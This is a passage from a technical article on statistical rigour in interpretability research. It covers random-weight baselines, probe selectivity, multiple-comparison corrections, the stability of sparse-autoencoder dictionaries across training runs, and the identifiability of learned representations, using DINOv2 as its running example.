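Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied the case closest to dictionary atoms in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For each sampled atom, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which marked words activated the atom. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only when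 the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed any consistent structure from the input.

A random network still passes on much of its input. In an untrained vision transformer, two patches of brown fur start with similar pixels and will usually end up with similar tokens. Heap and colleagues accept that a sparse autoencoder may be correctly describing this structure inherited from the input. They also found a difference that the description scores did not capture: in trained models, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while atoms from random models still responded to only one or a few.

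Success on a random network therefore weakens some claims but not others. It doesn't weaken the claim that fur and grass can be told apart from the tokens. But if the claim is that training taught DINOv2 to group the parts of a dog, an equally good result from an untrained copy removes the evidence. When the untrained copy does worse, only the difference can be credited to training. For Sanghavi's object-boundary probe, that difference was about 0.23 in average precision.

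*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. The interpreter states which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation to consider, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E_q[D(q(model), S_e(q))]

where q is a question drawn from the chosen set, q(model) is the true answer, S_e(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and D measures the difference. For a probe, e is the trained classifier and D is its classification loss.

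The interpreter then tests the result against a stated alternative, such as "a network with random weights would do as well". This means repeating the whole analysis on B random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a same-dog probe scores 80% on DINOv2, and 3 of 100 untrained copies score 80% or more. Then p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Twenty copies can be enough to get p below 0.05, since its smallest possible value is then 1/21. The size of the gain also matters. If the untrained copies average 78%, training adds only two points, however small p is.

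The paper tried this on language models. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. These results do not show that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors. Randomising only the later blocks would instead test what those blocks add, and comparing against a partly trained checkpoint would test what the rest of training adds.

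According to the paper, many of the improvements to methods so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe size, are themselves statistical controls. This is its response to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a general statistical framework.

The dictionary, like the network, can be random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models while keeping the atoms at or close to random starting directions. In the looser version, each atom could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at least 0.8. The descriptions from this version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal training.

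That comparison makes the dictionary look more random than it is. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, an atom within this limit can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting direction. Completely fixed atoms did worse, explaining 58% of the variance instead of 85% in one type of autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual evaluation scores, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

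*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that, for vision models, the established scores for atoms did not correlate with one another or with a new score based on how well a language model predicts an atom's activity from its description. An interpreter who reports only one score could therefore rank dictionaries very differently from someone who reports another.

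### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

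selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

An image version of the control task could use visual words. Suppose the real task is to say whether a patch belongs to an animal, so "fur" and "beak" are labelled yes and "grass" and "brick" no. For the control, the interpreter labels each word by coin toss, which might make "fur" and "grass" yes and the other two no. A linear probe that scores 90% on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 30 points. A large network that scores 92% and 88% has a selectivity of only 4 points, and its small advantage over the linear probe on the real task may come from its greater capacity.

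This differs from giving every patch its own random label. Nothing learned from the training images would then carry over to new ones, so even a very powerful probe would score at chance on the test.

The results for parts of speech were similar to the invented ones:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
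| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. The first layer of the language model ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may score higher because words are easier to recognise there. Claims about which layer of DINOv2 best represents depth or objects need the same caution.

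Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. A probe gives only a lower bound on the information in the vectors, so they recommend the most accurate one available. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the vectors encoding the answer. In place of a control task, they measure the gain over a reduced version of the vectors:

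G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Here, I is mutual information, T is the property, R is the full representation, and c(R) is what remains after removing the part of interest. In the experiments, c kept each word's identity and removed its context. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT than for the control in only five of eleven languages. For a probe that tests whether two patches belong to the same dog, c might keep only the colour and position of each patch.

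Pimentel and colleagues prove that a representation cannot contain more information about a property than the original input does, so the pixels already contain any information about the two dogs that DINOv2's representation does. A representation's usefulness depends on how easily later processing can read that information, so the size of the probe matters. It makes sense to report results for both a linear probe and the best available probe, each with its control accuracy.

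*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection to selectivity. It found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Low selectivity may simply mean that the vectors make words easy to recognise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by how few bits are needed to transmit the labels with it, and argues that this score needs no tuning for selectivity.

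To check a same-object probe, an interpreter could train it on random answers, with one fixed answer for each pair of visual words, so that "fur" with "grass" always counts as "same", for example. If the probe learns these answers easily, it has enough capacity to memorise which textures usually share an object. The representation might still encode object binding, but a high score on ordinary photographs would be less convincing evidence of it.

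### Too many comparisons

A dictionary of 32,000 atoms has about 512 million unordered pairs. If no two atoms were related and an interpreter accepted every pair with a p-value below 0.001, about 512,000 pairs would pass by chance. Anyone browsing that list could find hundreds that seem to make sense, such as "wheel" with "road".

Testing the list on new images removes most of these. If the interpreter applies the same threshold to a second, independent set of photographs, only about 512 of the chance relations should pass again. The second set must play no part in choosing the relations, the threshold or the dictionary. This test does not remove relations caused by a bias that both sets share. If every bicycle photograph in the collection comes from a race, "bicycle" will be associated with "helmet" in both sets.

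A correction for multiple tests makes the p-value threshold stricter. The Bonferroni method divides the acceptable risk of finding any false relation by the number of tests. For a 5% risk and 512 million pairs, each pair needs a p-value below about 10⁻¹⁰. If the interpreter uses one set of photographs to choose the 100 strongest pairs and tests only those on a second set, the threshold for each pair is 0.0005.

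The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false relations among those accepted. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than 0.05 × rank / m, and accepts it and every smaller one. With p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.028, 0.30 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass, whereas Bonferroni would accept only the first.

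Shuffling is often a safer way to get p-values for atoms, but reaching 10⁻¹⁰ would take about ten billion shuffles. A practical alternative is to shuffle the photographs separately for each atom, recompute all the relations, and record only the largest value. A relation in the unshuffled data that exceeds the largest value from each of 19 shuffles has a p-value of 1/20, already corrected for testing every pair. The interpreter should shuffle whole photographs instead of single patches, because 196 patches from one photograph of a lawn are not independent observations.

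Statistical significance is easy to reach because, with enough photographs, even "fur" and "brick" will show some reliable relation, if only because one is more common outdoors. A more useful test is whether the relation is clearly stronger than in a dictionary trained on the activations of an untrained network.

Searching for the one atom that best matches a concept creates the same problem. When Korznikov and colleagues selected the best of 73,728 atoms for each concept, a dictionary with fixed random directions reached 70% accuracy, the same as a normally trained one at that setting. Trained features did much better than chance on DINOv2 when *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) counted how many almost completely covered a broader category. Of 491,520 sparse autoencoder features, 479 passed, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors.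 Such matches are therefore rare but unlikely to be luck.

Researchers who use dictionaries to explore can reply that false leads are acceptable when they are looking for ideas worth testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees and exempts exploratory work from its requirements. This argument no longer applies once they report a relation as a finding about the model.

### Dictionaries that change between runs

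A relation between two atoms means little if both disappear when someone trains the dictionary again. *Archetypal SAE* measured this by pairing each atom d_i in one dictionary with a different atom in another, so as to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

stability = max_π (1/m) Σ_i d_i · d′_π(i)

Here m is the number of atoms and π(i) is the partner of atom i. Identical dictionaries score 1, even if their atoms are in a different order. The table shows results for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms trained on DINOv2's tokens, with only the random seed changed between runs:

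| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the codes | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The paper roughly interprets the TopK score to mean that half the concepts return and the other half are new. An average near 0.54 could also mean that most atoms have a moderately similar partner. In one example, the second most important atom for "rabbit" had a similarity of no more than 0.58 to any atom in another run.

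The archetypal method restricts where the atoms can lie. It first uses k-means to reduce the tokens to 32,000 centres, the rows of a matrix C, and then builds the dictionary as

D = WC + Λ

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to one, so each row of WC is a weighted average of real data. The small correction Λ lets the atoms move slightly away from those averages, which helps reconstruction. Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed. An ordinary autoencoder can place atoms anywhere, including in directions far from any real token.

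The gain in stability is large, with almost no loss of accuracy, but part of it may be an artefact of the setup. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that traces the stability to how the method is initialized and how the metric scores it. The published code initializes W as an identity matrix, so two runs that use the same centres begin with the same atoms. A fairer test would recompute the centres from different photographs and start the runs from different weights.

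Similar directions may also have different effects. Li removed an atom's contribution from a layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP, then separately removed the contribution of its partner from another run. If δ and δ′ are the resulting changes in the model's output, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over the same held-out images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the effects was no more than half the size of the first. Across three settings, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when the partners were shuffled.

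Two atoms can point in almost the same direction and still fail because they are active on different patches. At the edited layer, the error is 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the similarity of the directions, ρ is the similarity of the two atoms' activity across patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.96, ρ = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is 0.46, well above the limit. These dictionaries were unusually dense, so the exact pass rates may not apply to others. In one setting, each token activated 552 atoms on average, compared with 8 in Fel and colleagues' dictionary.

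One defense of dictionaries is that we should compare groups of atoms rather than single atoms. Li cites a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which groups of directions recurred across runs even though single atoms did not. That would make sense if each run divides one continuous concept at different points. An interpreter could therefore train several dictionaries, group atoms that seem to share a concept, and report only relations between groups that recur in most runs.

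### When several answers fit equally well

An interpretation can pass all these controls even if another fits the evidence equally well. A quantity is identifiable if the available observations allow only one value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of an explanation that is not identifiable. Two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off B leaves the output correct, which suggests that only A matters, but switching off A equally suggests that only B matters. Forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which rules out the explanation that only B matters, and forcing B on likewise rules out the explanation that only A matters.

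For representations, the simplest ambiguity is a rotation. Suppose a model encodes an object's size in one coordinate and its brightness in another, and someone rotates all the vectors by 45°:

| Object | Original vector | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| Large, light | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Large, dark | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Small, light | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Small, dark | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

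Rotation preserves dot products, so the relations between the objects stay the same, but neither new coordinate stands for size or brightness. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the model's output also stays the same. A random rotation is therefore a useful control for a claim about a single coordinate. It cannot test a claim based on similarity, because it leaves the similarities unchanged.

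We can sometimes recover the original axes by making extra assumptions. In the original version, an object's size gives no information about its brightness. After the rotation, a first coordinate of 1.41 means the second must be 0. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible, and here it would find the original axes. It fails if both factors follow a normal distribution with equal spread, because the coordinates then remain independent after any rotation.

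In 2019, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data. Disentanglement means learning a separate coordinate for each factor that varies in the data. The proof wouldn't work if the images determined the factors, but one can stretch each independent factor until it follows a normal distribution, rotate the factors together, and undo the stretching. The new factors are also independent and have the same distributions, but each one mixes the originals. Both sets can produce exactly the same images, so no one can tell from the images which set is the true one. As *Archetypal SAE* points out, the result does not depend on the type of data, so it also applies to sparse autoencoders trained on a model's vectors.

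This limit affects relations as well as axes. Unlike a rotation, the stretching changes distances, so two models could give the same outputs for every image but differ in which images they represent as similar. The dot products in one frozen DINOv2 are still facts about that model, but retraining might not reproduce them.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, separate agreement across runs from agreement with the true factors. Let f and f′ be the representations from two perfectly trained runs, and let u be the true factors. Then

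- agreement across runs means ‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε
- agreement with the true factors means ‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε

where h is a simple transformation, such as a rotation, and ε is the allowed error. A model could meet the first condition and fail the second by mixing size with brightness in the same way every time.

They prove that the intermediate vectors of several kinds of model, including MAE, agree across runs up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect training, and outputs that the data fully determine. The error in this agreement also depends on how much the later part of the network distorts distances. If it stretches or shrinks them locally by a factor of at most 1 + L, the error is proportional to √(2L + L²). This square root rises quickly at first, from 0 with no distortion to 0.14 at 1% and 0.46 at 10%. It is less clear whether the theorem covers DINO, because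 DINO's student copies a teacher that changes during training.

Agreement with the true factors further requires that the factors be independent and not normally distributed, that the process turning them into images preserve distances fairly well, and that the model reconstruct the images perfectly. A white square moving across a black background meets the condition on distances, since each small step changes the same number of pixels. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of condition is hard to test in real models.

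In their experiments, trained models agree up to a rotation only approximately. For two image classifiers trained separately with labels, the average difference after matching coordinates one to one was 38% of the width of the representation space. The best rotation reduced it to 21%, leaving much of the difference unexplained. For a pair of MAE models, ICA removed nearly 60% as much error as the best rotation did, without using information about which vectors in the two models came from the same image.

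To test agreement with the true factors, the researchers applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders trained on scenes with known factors. The average score for how well each coordinate isolated one factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65, above the 0.59 of the best specialised method. On the one dataset of real photographs, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers also used the known factors to choose the best models, which is impossible with unlabelled photographs.

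Dictionaries can also be consistent without being correct. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the common ones. Such a dictionary could find the same common directions in every run and still miss most of the 3,200.

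*Archetypal SAE* tested its method on collages of four objects. On DINOv2's vectors, the relaxed archetypal version detected the objects with 94.5% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for TopK. Each set of collages had between 9 and 20 kinds of object, so always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time. The archetypal result is clearly better than that, but the test used exactly one atom for each kind of object, and someone interpreting ordinary photographs would not know how many kinds there are.
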